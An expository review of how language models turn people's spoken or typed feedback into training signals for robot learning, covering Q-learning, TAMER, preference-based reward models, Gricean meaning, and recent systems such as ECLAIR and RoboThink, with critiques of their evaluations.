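# Language models as interpreters of human feedback in robot learning, and when they misread what the person meant

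## How a language model comes between a teacher and a robot

In interactive robot learning, a person teaches a robot while it practises, mostly by commenting on what it does. For most of the field's history, the comments had to come in a form that an engineer had fixed beforehand, such as a button or a short list of commands. Now a teacher can talk in ordinary language, and a large language model (a program that learns from huge quantities of text to produce its own) turns the talk into something a learning algorithm can use. Some researchers go further and let the model do the commenting. In both cases, the robot learns from the model's interpretation of what the person wanted.

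### A robot, a grid and a cube

In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo had people teach a wheeled robot, a few inches in size, to fetch a cube and put it down in a marked place. They divided the floor into 25 cells. A *state* is the information the robot uses to choose what to do. In this task, it consists of the cell the robot occupies and whether it has picked up the cube, which makes 50 states. The robot has six *actions*: go up, down, left or right, pick up the cube, and put it down. A *policy* is the rule that selects an action in each state, and this robot's policy would fit in a table of 50 rows.

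In reinforcement learning the robot finds a good policy by trial and error. A *reward function* scores what it does, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. Q-learning, the algorithm in this experiment, keeps one number for every pairing of state and action (300 of them on the grid), an estimate of all the reward to come if the robot takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, a survey of the field, give the update that follows each step:

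Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In this formula, s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the state the robot reaches; the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much future reward counts. Suppose the only reward is 10 points for putting the cube in the right place, with α at 0.5, γ at 0.9 and all estimates at zero. The robot has to reach its first success by luck, and that success raises the value of the final action to 5 and changes no other estimate. The second success raises the value of the action before it to 2.25. Each successful run extends the learned values back by one more step.

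Besides exploring slowly, this method needs somebody to write a reward function, which is easy to get wrong even for the grid. Tarakli and colleagues measured the robot's performance by counting steps, with fewer being better, and an attempt ended as soon as the robot put the cube down. A robot that dropped the cube early could therefore have finished in fewer steps than one that did the job. To correct for this, they added penalties of 10 points for leaving the cube in the wrong place and 15 for never picking it up. For scrambling an egg, it is hard to know how to even start writing a reward function.

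### Teaching by approval

A person watching can spare the robot much of this. She can say that a move was wrong (evaluative feedback), which move would have been right (corrective feedback), or what to do next (guiding feedback). If the robot has six actions to choose from, "wrong" rules out only one, while a correction gives the right one. A correction applies to the robot's previous state and guidance to its current one, so the row of the table that "left" should change depends on which the teacher meant.

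TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, learns from evaluative feedback alone. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) gave trainers two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. The program uses the key presses to fit a model of the trainer, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much approval action a would earn in state s, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, its predicted approval eventually falls below another's and the program tries something else. The program does not add up future approval as Q-learning adds up future reward, because a trainer who sees the robot turn away from the cube already knows where that leads and judges the turn accordingly. Silence does not change the model, since it may only mean that the trainer has stopped watching.

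The experiments were small and ran in simulation. Nine people trained programs to play Tetris, and by the third game these programs cleared about 66 lines on average. One program that learned without a teacher needed 120 games to reach 50 lines, though other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. Another nineteen people trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. The car acted roughly every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each key press over what the car had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. Approval from laypeople was enough to reach a decent policy quickly, but well-tuned programs without a teacher could overtake it with enough practice.

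But two keys can only signal right or wrong, and people want to say more. In a user study for *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that people used the reward signal to guide the robot's future actions as well as to judge its past ones. An algorithm that treats every key press as a judgment of past actions will record "yes, go there next" as praise for whatever the robot had just done. This kind of misreading predates language models. When Thomaz and Breazeal modified the robot to accept guidance, learning improved on several measures.

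A *preference label* records which of two behaviours a person thought better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot practising. The contractors typically took three to five seconds to choose. They could also declare a tie or say that they could not compare the clips. The researchers excluded the pairs that contractors could not compare from the data.

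A *reward model* is a reward function learned from data like these rather than written by an engineer. Christiano and colleagues fitted a neural network to predict the contractors' choices, assuming that the probability of preferring clip 1 is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the network's total rewards for the two clips. If clip 1's total is one point higher, the probability of preferring it is 73%. The robot then learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the network supplying the reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 labels came close to training on the true reward, and 900 labels, which took less than an hour to provide, were enough to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips. The fitting also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which accounts for occasional slips but not for a labeller who makes the same mistake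 every time.

### Why speech had to wait

People have long wanted to teach machines by talking to them. Najar and Chetouani trace the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1950 imagined teaching a machine English and then instructing it like a child, and to John McCarthy's early "Advice Taker". The obstacle was that each feedback channel needed its own engineering. A verdict can enter the algorithm directly as plus or minus one, but a correction or a piece of guidance has to be translated into one particular action the robot can take, and somebody must build that mapping.

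The usual solution was to write the mapping by hand, which required a programmer for each new task and limited every teacher to the same signals. The alternative was to train a parser on sentences paired with the intended commands, but people first had to collect and annotate many such pairs. Knox and Stone considered spoken advice in 2009 and saw its appeal, but general language recognition was unsolved, and many advice-taking systems required the teacher to write advice in a scripting or programming language. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes a later driving system that transcribes a person's voice instructions and passes them to a classifier built on BERT, an early language model. The classifier maps the instructions to the car's actions, but it can choose only from a fixed list.

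With a current language model, a written prompt describing the task, the possible actions and the desired form of answer replaces most of this work. ECLAIR, the system that Tarakli and colleagues built for the cube task, uses such a prompt to extract a verdict, a correction and guidance from a single spoken remark. Engineers mostly no longer fix the meaning of each signal in advance, and a given signal is no longer guaranteed to mean the same thing every time.

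### From intent to policy

Suppose the grid lies on a table, and the teacher sees the robot carrying the cube along the edge. She fears that the cube will fall and calls out "Not there!" Five steps connect her wish to the robot's later behaviour, and some of what she meant can be lost at each.

1. Her *intent* is to keep the cube away from the edge, but she may not have known that she minded until she saw the robot there.
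2. Her *words* leave out the edge, the fall and the cube, all of which seem too obvious to mention.
3. The model's *interpretation* has to fill in what she left out, and it may take "there" for the cell, the direction or the destination.
4. The *training signal* may be a bare minus one for going right in one of the 50 states, which has no room for her reason even if the model got it.
5. The *policy* that comes out of the learning may avoid that single move and take the cube along the edge two cells further on.

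A misreading, in the strict sense, happens during interpretation, when the model's reading differs from what the teacher meant. A robot doing the wrong thing is only weak evidence of a misreading, because the teacher's words may have given too little information for any listener, or the learning algorithm may have mishandled a good signal. The advice-taking procedure that Najar and Chetouani describe also has five steps, but it starts when the system requests or receives the advice, then covers converting it, using it and judging its value. This is a sensible way to organise software, but it leaves out what the teacher meant before she spoke, which is needed to check the model's reading.

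### Interpreter and substitute judge

So far, the model has been an *interpreter* that translates the comments of a person watching the robot. It can also be a *substitute judge* that makes the comments itself. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, Lafite-RL. Before training, a person writes one prompt about understanding the scene and another about evaluating the robot's motion, and has no further part in the training. Every four time steps, the model receives a description of the scene, including the coordinates of the gripper and the objects, and answers "good move" or "bad move". The program converts this answer to plus or minus one and adds it to the task's own reward.

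In simulation, robots trained with these verdicts succeeded at pushing buttons 70.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for robots trained without them. For taking an umbrella out of a stand, the success rate rose from 26.1% to 68.7%. Each setting had three training runs. The language model was a small one from 2023, so the figures are dated, but the design has a limitation that still matters. The robot also received 100 points from the environment whenever it reached the goal. The experiment therefore tested whether the model's verdicts help a robot reach a goal that somebody had already coded, not whether a human teacher would have given the same verdicts.

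Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi's survey reviews human feedback and the use of language models in separate sections. There is also good reason to separate the evidence on models that interpret a person's feedback from the evidence on models that judge in the person's place. An interpreter succeeds if its output matches what the speaker meant by a particular remark. It can often do this without understanding the scene, since "you should have gone left" is clear to someone who has never seen the grid. A substitute judge has no remark to interpret, so it must work out what happened and supply a view of what people want. It succeeds if its judgment matches what the person would have said had she been watching. A model could judge scenes well and still mistake the teacher's "right" for praise when she meant a direction. The difference grows when the teacher makes errors, because a perfect interpreter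 passes on her mistaken correction, while a judge may do better on the task by ignoring what she would have said. The same caution applies when a model fills in preference labels from a task description.

A *vision-language model* (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video. Chu and colleagues gave their model exact coordinates from a simulator. Such coordinates aren't readily available in a real room, and they suggested using VLMs to add visual information. A judge built on a VLM can work from camera images, and an interpreter built on one might be able to tell which object a person means by "that one".

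A *vision-language-action* (VLA) policy also produces the robot's movements. According to Kadam and Parsa's survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), developers start with a VLM that has broad knowledge from the internet and train it further until it outputs robot actions, typically a short sequence at a time. The training data consist largely of demonstrations. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which each demonstration pairs a sequence of images and actions with an instruction that states the goal. A remark in the middle of a task, such as "a bit gentler", differs from these instructions because it doesn't state the goal. Hi Robot, one design that accepts live corrections, places a VLM above the VLA policy to interpret what the user says and express it in words as the next subtask. Google's Gemini 4 Argon instead controls robot arms by writing and running code. Kadam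 and Parsa also review evidence that some VLA policies with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, so a robot that makes a mistake after a correction may still have interpreted the correction correctly.

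## What it means to understand a correction

To call an interpretation of a correction wrong, we need to know what a right one would be. A natural standard is whether the language model identifies what the teacher wanted. That can mean several things, and a model can get one of them right while missing another.

When the teacher called out "Not there!" as the robot carried a cube along the edge of a table, the *literal content* of her words was only that some unnamed place was wrong. She *meant* that the robot should stop carrying the cube along the edge. She said it because of her *preferences*. She would rather wait longer than have the cube fall, and she doesn't mind the robot moving along the edge when its gripper is empty. The *behaviour she would approve* if she saw it may differ from what she asked for. She might have been pleased if the robot had moved slowly along the edge with a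 firm grip and delivered the cube safely.

What a speaker means is the hardest of these to pin down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* starts from the intuition that a speaker means whatever she intends to get across. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, says more precisely that a person means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect her audience partly through their recognition of that intention. He gives the example of two policemen. One stops a car by standing in its way, which works whether or not the driver understands him. The other waves, which works only if the driver sees what the wave is for. What the second policeman meant depends on the effect he intended. Context often makes the intended effect clear, as when a man at a fire calls for a "pump" and does not want a bicycle pump.

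Grice counted only the speaker's primary intention as part of the meaning. If the teacher says "left" so that the robot will reach the cube, she means that it should go left, and reaching the cube is a further aim.

*Intent* covers what the person wants the robot to do or care about, whether or not her words fully express it, so it includes the preferences behind a remark as well as its meaning. An interpretation is *faithful* if it identifies the change in the robot's behaviour or priorities that the speaker meant her remark to bring about when she made it, and leaves open whatever she left open. Otherwise it is a misreading. A faithful interpretation need not recover all of her intent, since one remark rarely conveys all of it. Finding the objects and reasons she left unsaid is a separate problem.

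### Feedback as communication

A robot could treat each press of an approval button simply as reward, and its behaviour would change without it having to work out why the teacher pressed. It could also treat the press as a message, which it would have to interpret. The trainers whom Thomaz and Breazeal observed were evidently sending messages, because they used the reward signal to steer the robot's next move.

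Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, ran a cleaner test in which people trained a virtual dog to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. If the owner praises each step along the path and scolds each step into the garden, the dog can walk up the path, cut back through the garden and start again. With four praises worth 0.5 each and two scoldings worth −0.5 each, the dog gains a point every lap. A dog that wanted only to collect reward, and cared enough about future reward, would keep circling and never enter the house. An owner who thinks of praise as a reward for the dog to collect should therefore avoid creating such a loop, for instance by saving praise for the door, but an owner who uses praise to mean "that was the right step" has no reason to.

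In the first experiment, 39 people responded to 24 single moves by a dog on a scale that ran from a mild shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that added up to a net gain around the loop. The average gain was 1.20, on a scale where the largest reward was worth 1. Of the participants, 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they were not assuming that dogs ignore future rewards. In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight game days, and on the last day the dog walked the loop in front of them. Twenty-four of them, a smaller majority, still gave it a net reward for behaviour they did not want.

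Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, later added experiments in which people taught live learning algorithms. Some algorithms treated feedback as reward and others as a signal about which actions were correct. Across all the experiments, people were strongly biased towards using feedback to communicate. People who receive feedback also look for a message in it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates. So even a button press needs interpreting, because a robot using Q-learning could record the teacher's key presses perfectly and still go round the loop.

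Language gives the teacher many more ways to send a message. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) studied what people say when their feedback is unrestricted. In its game, one player had eight seconds to steer a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. A second player, who could see the values, then typed feedback. Across 104 pairs playing ten rounds each, a verdict such as "good job" appeared in 63% of rounds and a description such as "yellow is bad" in 34%. Only 6% contained a statement of what the learner should have done, so a system that accepted only corrections would have missed most of the teaching.

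To learn from all three kinds of remark, Sumers and colleagues assumed that the tone of a message reflects how the teacher values the things it is about:

ζ = f · w + noise

Here ζ is the sentiment of the message, from strongly negative to strongly positive, f lists the features it concerns, and w holds the weights, or how much each feature is worth to the teacher. "Good job" concerns everything the learner has just collected, "top left would have been better" concerns the objects in that corner, and "yellow is bad" concerns yellow. The program looks for the weights that best explain all the messages together. If the learner collects pink and yellow shapes and hears "good job", the estimated weights of both colours rise, and a later "yellow is bad" lowers yellow's weight relative to pink's.

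One version of the learner took the teacher's words literally, and another made two assumptions about why people say what they say. The second version treated a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as a recommendation, and it gradually lowered the value of features the teacher did not mention. With new human teachers, the literal version averaged 34.7% of the best possible score over ten rounds, and the second version averaged 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores, averaged 44.3%. The gain of about eight points came entirely from the assumptions about the speaker, but the game had only nine kinds of shape, and those assumptions could easily fail in a kitchen.

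Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a formula for such assumptions. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice among the things the teacher could have said or done. She is more likely to choose an option that leads to behaviour she values:

P(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here, r(c) is the average reward, by her standards, of the behaviour that remark c allows. The sum runs over all the remarks c′ she might have made, and β sets how reliably she chooses the best one. Christiano and colleagues' formula for pairs of clips is a special case, with two options and β equal to 1.

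Their example is the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still obeys it, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot initially thinks the person is equally likely to want it to cross by a bridge or stay put. The behaviour she wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. Her instruction allows both, so their average value is 0.5 whichever she wants. "Stay where you are" would be worth 0 if she wanted the robot to cross and 1 if she wanted it to stay. With β at 2, she would choose the water instruction 73% of the time if she wanted the robot to cross and 27% if she wanted it to stay. On hearing it, the robot should therefore be 73% confident that she wants it to cross. Its confidence rises from 50% only because she did not say "Stay where you are".

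By the same reasoning, Jeon and colleagues take a punishment as a sign that the teacher prefers what she expected to what the robot did, not as a low score for the behaviour. They present the formula as a way to unify existing methods, and it does not establish that people choose their words this way. They acknowledge that the robot never observes the options the teacher considered and may assume the wrong ones. If she never considered "stay where you are", the 73% has no basis. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would write by hand.

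The main objection to all this is that people are not consistent speakers. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, which compared two groups of 17 teachers, one group praised correct moves and the other praised the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. In the second experiment, praise for correct steps shrank as the dog improved, so a smaller treat did not mean a worse step. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) point out that some trainers use silence as a signal, but TAMER learns nothing from it. According to *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), people can teach each other simple concepts almost optimally by example, but they do not teach as the idealised reasoners in the theory would. Sumers and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained a neural network to predict the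 teacher's values directly from messages. It did much better when it learned from many teachers' messages together than from one teacher at a time, and they suspected that individual habits of speech were misleading it.

This is a good objection to any fixed rule for decoding feedback. It does little to support the idea that feedback is simply reward, because only one of the 39 teachers in the first dog experiment taught in a way that suited a learner that tries to collect reward. An interpreter has to learn how each person talks, and it will have little evidence in the first few minutes.

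### Difficult cases

Suppose the robot picks up the cube for the first time but then puts it down in the wrong place, and the teacher says "Well done!" to encourage it. The literal rule from the shapes game would credit everything the robot did on that run, including the mistake at the end. A more faithful interpretation is that the run went better than she expected, which is little evidence about the final step. If she was only being kind and did not mean to change the robot's behavior, a faithful interpretation would leave it as it was.

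A correction can be mistaken. Grice describes a bus conductor who rings the bell three times to signal that the bus is full. The rings mean that the bus is full even if he is wrong. Similarly, if a teacher says "left" because she believes the cube is on the left, she means left, and a faithful interpretation is "left" even if the cube is on the right. If she knows the cube is on the right but says "left" by accident, she means right. An interpreter that has only the transcript cannot tell these cases apart. Deciding whether to follow a mistaken correction is separate from interpreting it, and a system that silently fixes the teacher's errors while interpreting her leaves no record that it overruled her.

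People also change their minds. Someone who was happy to drive through puddles on Monday may want to avoid them on Thursday, after washing the car. Monday's interpretation was right at the time, so her annoyance on Thursday is not evidence of a misreading. But the learning algorithm can still mishandle the change. The regression in the shapes game assumes a single fixed set of weights, so it averages two equally strong but conflicting remarks into a compromise the person never held. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that learns from speech and physical corrections together, assumes only that preferences stay fixed within a session.

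The hardest case is a person who has no view yet. She says "keep away from the puddles", and the robot needs a figure for how many puddles are as bad as one traffic cone, which she has never thought about. Grice noticed that when we ask a speaker afterwards what she meant, she occasionally decides on an answer rather than remembering one, as when a philosopher explains an unclear passage in his own work. He considered such cases very special, but they may be ordinary in robot learning, where a reward function needs a number for every feature and few people have such numbers in mind. Any exact number goes beyond what she meant. The faithful interpretation is that fewer puddles are better, leaving open how puddles compare with cones until she has formed a view.

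### Five yardsticks

The easiest way to check an interpretation is to compare it with an annotator's reading of the same remark. Sumers and colleagues labelled 685 remarks by hand as verdicts, corrections or descriptions and trained a classifier to reproduce the labels. It scored 0.86 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels and reaches 1 when there are none. But the labels record only each remark's type, and an annotator can misread a word like "left" in the same way as the model.

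Two other measures require knowing the person's true reward weights. One is the *error in the reward weights* that the robot learns. The other is *regret*, which is how much worse the robot's choice is than the best available, measured by the person's true preferences. Weight error can be a poor proxy for regret, as a small example shows.

A car can take route A, which passes one cone, or route B, which passes three puddles. The owner's true weights are −1 per cone and −0.3 per puddle, so B is slightly better, scoring −0.9 to A's −1. The table shows what happens if the car learns one weight wrongly.

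| Weights (cone, puddle) | Error in the wrong weight | Score for A | Score for B | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −0.3 (true) | none | −1 | −0.9 | B | 0 |
| −1, −0.4 | 0.1 | −1 | −1.2 | A | 0.1 |
| −5, −0.3 | 4 | −5 | −0.9 | B | 0 |

The error of 0.1 sends the car down the worse route, while an error forty times as large does no harm. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the choice, so Abi Nader and colleagues use a more careful measure that scales both sets of weights to a common length before comparing them. This gives errors of about 0.004 and 0.027, so the harmless error still looks nearly seven times worse.

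Regret gives the right answer for this pair of routes, but it depends on which choices the car faces. A car that learned −5 per cone would go through 16 puddles to avoid one cone, with a regret of 3.8. When the choice is between one cone and some number of puddles, the car that learned −0.4 per puddle chooses wrongly only if there are exactly three puddles. A test on short routes with few puddles would favour the car that learned −5 per cone, even though its fault is larger.

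Another test is whether the person *approves of the result*. In a study of 15 non-expert drivers, Abi Nader and colleagues compared their full system with learning from steering corrections alone. The full system had a lower weight error and the drivers ranked it higher, so the two measures agreed, but they can differ. The owner who watches her car take route B will be satisfied whether it learned −0.3 per puddle and −1 per cone or −0.3 and −5. If it takes route A, she may not notice a difference of 0.1. She may also disapprove of a drive that followed from a faithful interpretation, because the car skidded or because she has since changed her mind.

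In both the shapes game and the driving study, the researchers supplied the preferences. Sumers and colleagues assigned each teacher a set of values for the shapes, and Abi Nader and colleagues showed the drivers the behaviour to teach. This made the errors measurable but excluded teachers who had not decided what they wanted. With a robot at home, nobody knows the true weights, so weight error and regret can't be measured directly.

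Besides her approval, the remaining evidence is *the speaker's own confirmation*. It is the most direct evidence of what she meant, though, as Grice noted, she may be deciding how her words should be taken rather than remembering what she meant. She will also say yes to almost any vague question. A yes to "Do you want me to avoid puddles?" fits all three rows of the table. Asking "Would you go through three puddles to avoid one cone?" exposes the car that learned −0.4, and asking the same about sixteen puddles exposes the one that learned −5.

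## Translating spoken advice into training signals

An interpreter has to convert its interpretation of a remark into a form the robot can use, and that form limits how much of the meaning is preserved. Most systems have produced labels on actions, rewards for states, rewritten instructions or program code. A few use other forms, such as a relevance mask (which marks each feature as relevant to the remark or not), a temporary bias on the robot's movements, or reward weights with a confidence estimate.

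### Labels and actions

After every move, ECLAIR, the system from the cube experiment, transcribes what the teacher said and sends it to a language model together with the move. The model turns each remark into at most three items: a verdict, a correction and a piece of guidance. Its prompt includes a few sample remarks with the correct output for each.

Tarakli and colleagues give an example in which the robot has just gone left and the teacher says "That's wrong! You should have gone right. Now try to go up!" The model outputs −1, "right" and "up". The program uses the verdict to change its estimate for going left:

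Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [h − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state in which the robot made its mistake, a is "left" and h is the verdict, −1. The correction changes the estimate for going right, written a_c, in the same state:

Q′(s, a_c) = Q(s, a_c) + α [1 − Q(s, a_c)]

If both estimates start at zero and α is 0.5, "left" falls to −0.5 and "right" rises to 0.5. Repeating the remark in the same state would move them to −0.75 and 0.75. Neither formula includes the next state's estimate, which ordinary Q-learning uses to pass value from one cell to another, so the two updates change only two of the robot's 300 numbers. The guidance makes the robot go up on its next move, whatever the estimates are, but doesn't change any of them. If the teacher wants the robot to go up from there on later attempts too, she has to praise the move after the robot makes it.

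This format works well for comments on single moves but loses much of what people say about anything larger. A correction counts as full praise for the action it names, whether the teacher thinks that action is slightly better or the only safe one. The teacher has no way to indicate that right and up would both have been fine. At best, "Not there!" becomes a −1 for a single move. Because the output is small, though, researchers can write down the correct answer for a remark and check whether the model produced it.

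To test the whole system, Tarakli and colleagues recruited 12 people from their university. Each taught the robot for eight episodes with ECLAIR and eight with TAMER, in random order. With ECLAIR, the robot came close to an expert's performance within the first few episodes, while with TAMER it succeeded only towards the end. Tarakli and colleagues report that ECLAIR was more than 70% more effective over all the teaching episodes (p < 0.0001). How many people the results cover is unclear. The label on the performance graph gives ten, but the average numbers of visits to each cell include 0.091, 0.18 and 0.27, which look like multiples of 1/11 and would suggest eleven people.

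The comparison does not isolate the effect of interpretation, because the types of feedback and the interface also differed. ECLAIR's users spoke into a tablet and could give three kinds of feedback, while TAMER's users could give only verdicts, by pressing buttons labelled "correct" and "wrong". Tarakli and colleagues chose buttons to stop people from using verdicts as guidance. But a teacher who can name the next move can walk the robot through the task before it has learned anything, so some of ECLAIR's early success may have come from the teacher's guidance. The robot had evidently learned the route by the later episodes, when ECLAIR's users had almost stopped giving advice. A better test of the interpreter would give the button group buttons for verdicts, corrections and next moves. If people then did worse with speech than with buttons, the gap would measure how much transcription and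 interpretation reduced performance.

In a separate test of interpretation alone, Tarakli and colleagues wrote 20 pieces of advice with the correct labels and ran the model on them with three random seeds. The model's accuracy stayed about the same when they removed the examples from the prompt, reworded the prompt, or translated the advice into Arabic, French, Italian and Spanish.

Twenty remarks are too few to establish much about the model's accuracy. Even if the model had got all of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would extend down to about 83%, because a model with that accuracy gets 20 out of 20 in roughly one test in forty (0.832²⁰ ≈ 0.025). Such a model would misread about five of every 30 remarks a teacher made. The extra seeds only show whether the model gives the same answer each time it receives the same remark, so counting the 60 answers as 60 separate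 remarks would wrongly raise the lower limit to 94%. The test could also miss a real weakness in one of the languages, because a fall from 20 correct answers to 16 would not be statistically significant.

Tarakli and colleagues wrote the test remarks themselves, so they knew what each one meant. Advice invented for a test is probably clearer than what people say while a robot is moving in the wrong direction. The user study produced over 18 hours of sessions, and a sample of remarks from those, with the speakers' own account of what they had meant, would have been much stronger evidence.

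### Rewards for states

A longer list of labels can preserve more of a remark's meaning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed translating what people say into the rigid format that a reward model learns from, before language models were good enough to do it. In *From Words To Rewards* (2026), Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi use a language model as the translator. Their prompt contains the remark, the states the robot passed through, and the names and positions of landmarks such as a sofa. The model first classifies the remark, since "to the left of the lamp is good" might praise a past step or suggest a future one. It then outputs a list of states, each with a reward. For comparison, they also tested a sentiment method in the style of Sumers and colleagues, which gave one score to the robot's whole path and so could not represent a remark that praises the start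 and criticises the end.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Text Feedback (RLHTF)*, a poster by Martin-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi on an earlier version of the method, works through an example with a simulated two-jointed arm. A person watching says "Go to the left of the blue point", which is in square 20q. The model outputs a positive reward for a state with the fingertip in square 20p, a speed of zero and no value for the angle of the arm. The person mentioned neither the angle nor stopping, so the model was right to leave the angle blank, but it added the zero speed itself. In the 2026 version, the program fills each blank with a value picked at random from the states the robot has visited. Random values tend to average out over many remarks, but a zero that the model adds every time would teach the robot to stop.

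In the main experiment, a simulated robot took ten steps, each to the right or up, on a 5-by-10 grid with furniture in it. It was supposed to follow a grey path that only the 26 human participants, mostly university students, could see. They watched an attempt, typed a remark, and repeated this until they had made four remarks. For each cell, the program estimated the probability that the cell was on the path, starting at 0.5. One positive label raised the estimate to 0.75, and one negative label lowered it to 0.25. One label of each kind returned it to 0.5, so a misread label could cancel a correct one.

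Without guidance, participants often wrote feedback that the model could not use. One told the robot to follow the grey path to the star, which is clear to anyone looking at the picture, but the model had no information about the path or the star. Others told the robot to go back to its first attempt, which was not in the prompt, or described movements ("go up more on the right"), which cannot be expressed as a list of good and bad cells. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore gave some participants five instructions. Participants were not to compare attempts, mention the path or the star, or describe movements. They were to say which steps were good or bad, or identify good and bad places by their position relative to the furniture.

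After four remarks, the robot followed the path exactly in 25.5% of the 51 sessions where people had instructions on how to phrase their feedback, and in none of the 45 sessions where they had no instructions. Without instructions, teaching the robot in ordinary language had no measurable advantage over having people choose between two paths (p = 0.55). With instructions, people did part of the translation that was otherwise left to the model.

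Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared a robot that learned from people's language feedback with a simulated robot that received the true reward for every cell it visited. After one round of feedback, the robot with human teachers was ahead, because a remark such as "go above the clock" can point to a cell the robot has never entered. After four rounds, the simulated robot was slightly ahead, though the difference was not significant.

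With instructions, 70.6% of the labels were correct. The instructions reportedly raised accuracy by 19.1%. If that means percentage points, about half the labels were correct without them, no better than a coin toss. A label counted as correct if it matched the true path, whatever the participant had meant. If someone miscounted and praised step six instead of step seven, a faithful interpretation would have produced a wrong label. The 29.4% of labels that were wrong therefore include both the participants' mistakes and the model's, and the study gives no way to separate them.

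Some of the errors came from the models, because the five that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested produced different labels from the same remarks. Labels that all five produced were correct 84% of the time, compared with 43% for labels that only one produced. The researchers suggest keeping only the labels that a majority of models agree on. That would remove many errors, but about one in six of the unanimous labels was still wrong, and a vote among models can't be used to detect that the person miscounted.

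A better model would probably solve only part of the problem. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues replayed the recorded remarks through seven models, the share of perfect paths with instructions rose from 9.8% for GPT-3.5 to 31.4% for the best model. Without instructions, no model got above 8.8%. Newer models would probably do better in both conditions, but they still could not work out where the first attempt went unless the prompt includes that information. Some of the improvement therefore has to come from adding more of what the speaker can see and remember to the prompt.

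The paper also tests the method on the robot arm and a simulated Rubik's Cube, whose front face had to show an orange X. After ten remarks, the arm's reward had risen by 40% and the cube showed the X. One of the researchers gave the feedback in both cases, and all ten remarks about the cube restated the goal. These results show that the method can work when there are too many states to list, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work with other people's remarks.

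A list of states could capture much more of what "Not there!" means than ECLAIR's three items could. It could give a low reward to all 16 border cells when the robot is holding the cube, but the model would have to infer all this from two words. The list would also leave out her reason. With rewards of only 0 and 1, as on the grid, it could not show that dropping the cube is worse than taking a detour.

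### Rewritten instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy has no table of states to label, but an interpreter can leave the policy unchanged and rewrite its instructions. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with Fast-WAM, a world action model, which is a type of policy closely related to VLAs. World action models build on video generators, which can predict how a scene will unfold, and turn what the generators have learned into movements. A vision-language model, usually Claude Opus 5.5, watches the robot, compares its actions with the user's request, and writes a plain command if the request is indirect. All the experiments ran in simulation with scripted requests.

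An interpreter can help by rewriting a request as a plain command even when the request is unambiguous, because the policy handles only a narrow range of phrasings. People easily recognise "the stove needs to be on now" as a request to turn on the stove, but a policy may not. In a test with 30 rewordings of each of three tasks, a version of Fast-WAM with some extra training succeeded only 51% of the time. Separate feedback about the robot's movements raised this to 57%, and having the vision-language model rewrite the requests as well raised it to 73%. Rewriting also raised the success rate of a second policy, Cosmos Policy, from 76% to 90% with no extra training.

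Corrections given in the middle of a task are harder to follow than instructions given at the start. Zhang and colleagues gave the robot the wrong task and let it carry out three short bursts of movement. A script then supplied the right instruction, so no misreading was possible. Even so, Fast-WAM completed the new task in only 7% of episodes. It had been trained to follow instructions from the usual starting positions, but here it was partway through another task, perhaps with the wrong object in its gripper.

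In their remedy, the robot opens its gripper and runs its past movements backwards before acting on the new instruction. The table shows how often it completed the corrected request.

| What changed after three bursts | Policy | New instruction only | Undo first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Fast-WAM | 7% | 91% |
| The task | Cosmos Policy | 20% | 100% |
| The object to fetch | Fast-WAM | 71% | 100% |
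| The object to fetch | Cosmos Policy | 47% | 100% |

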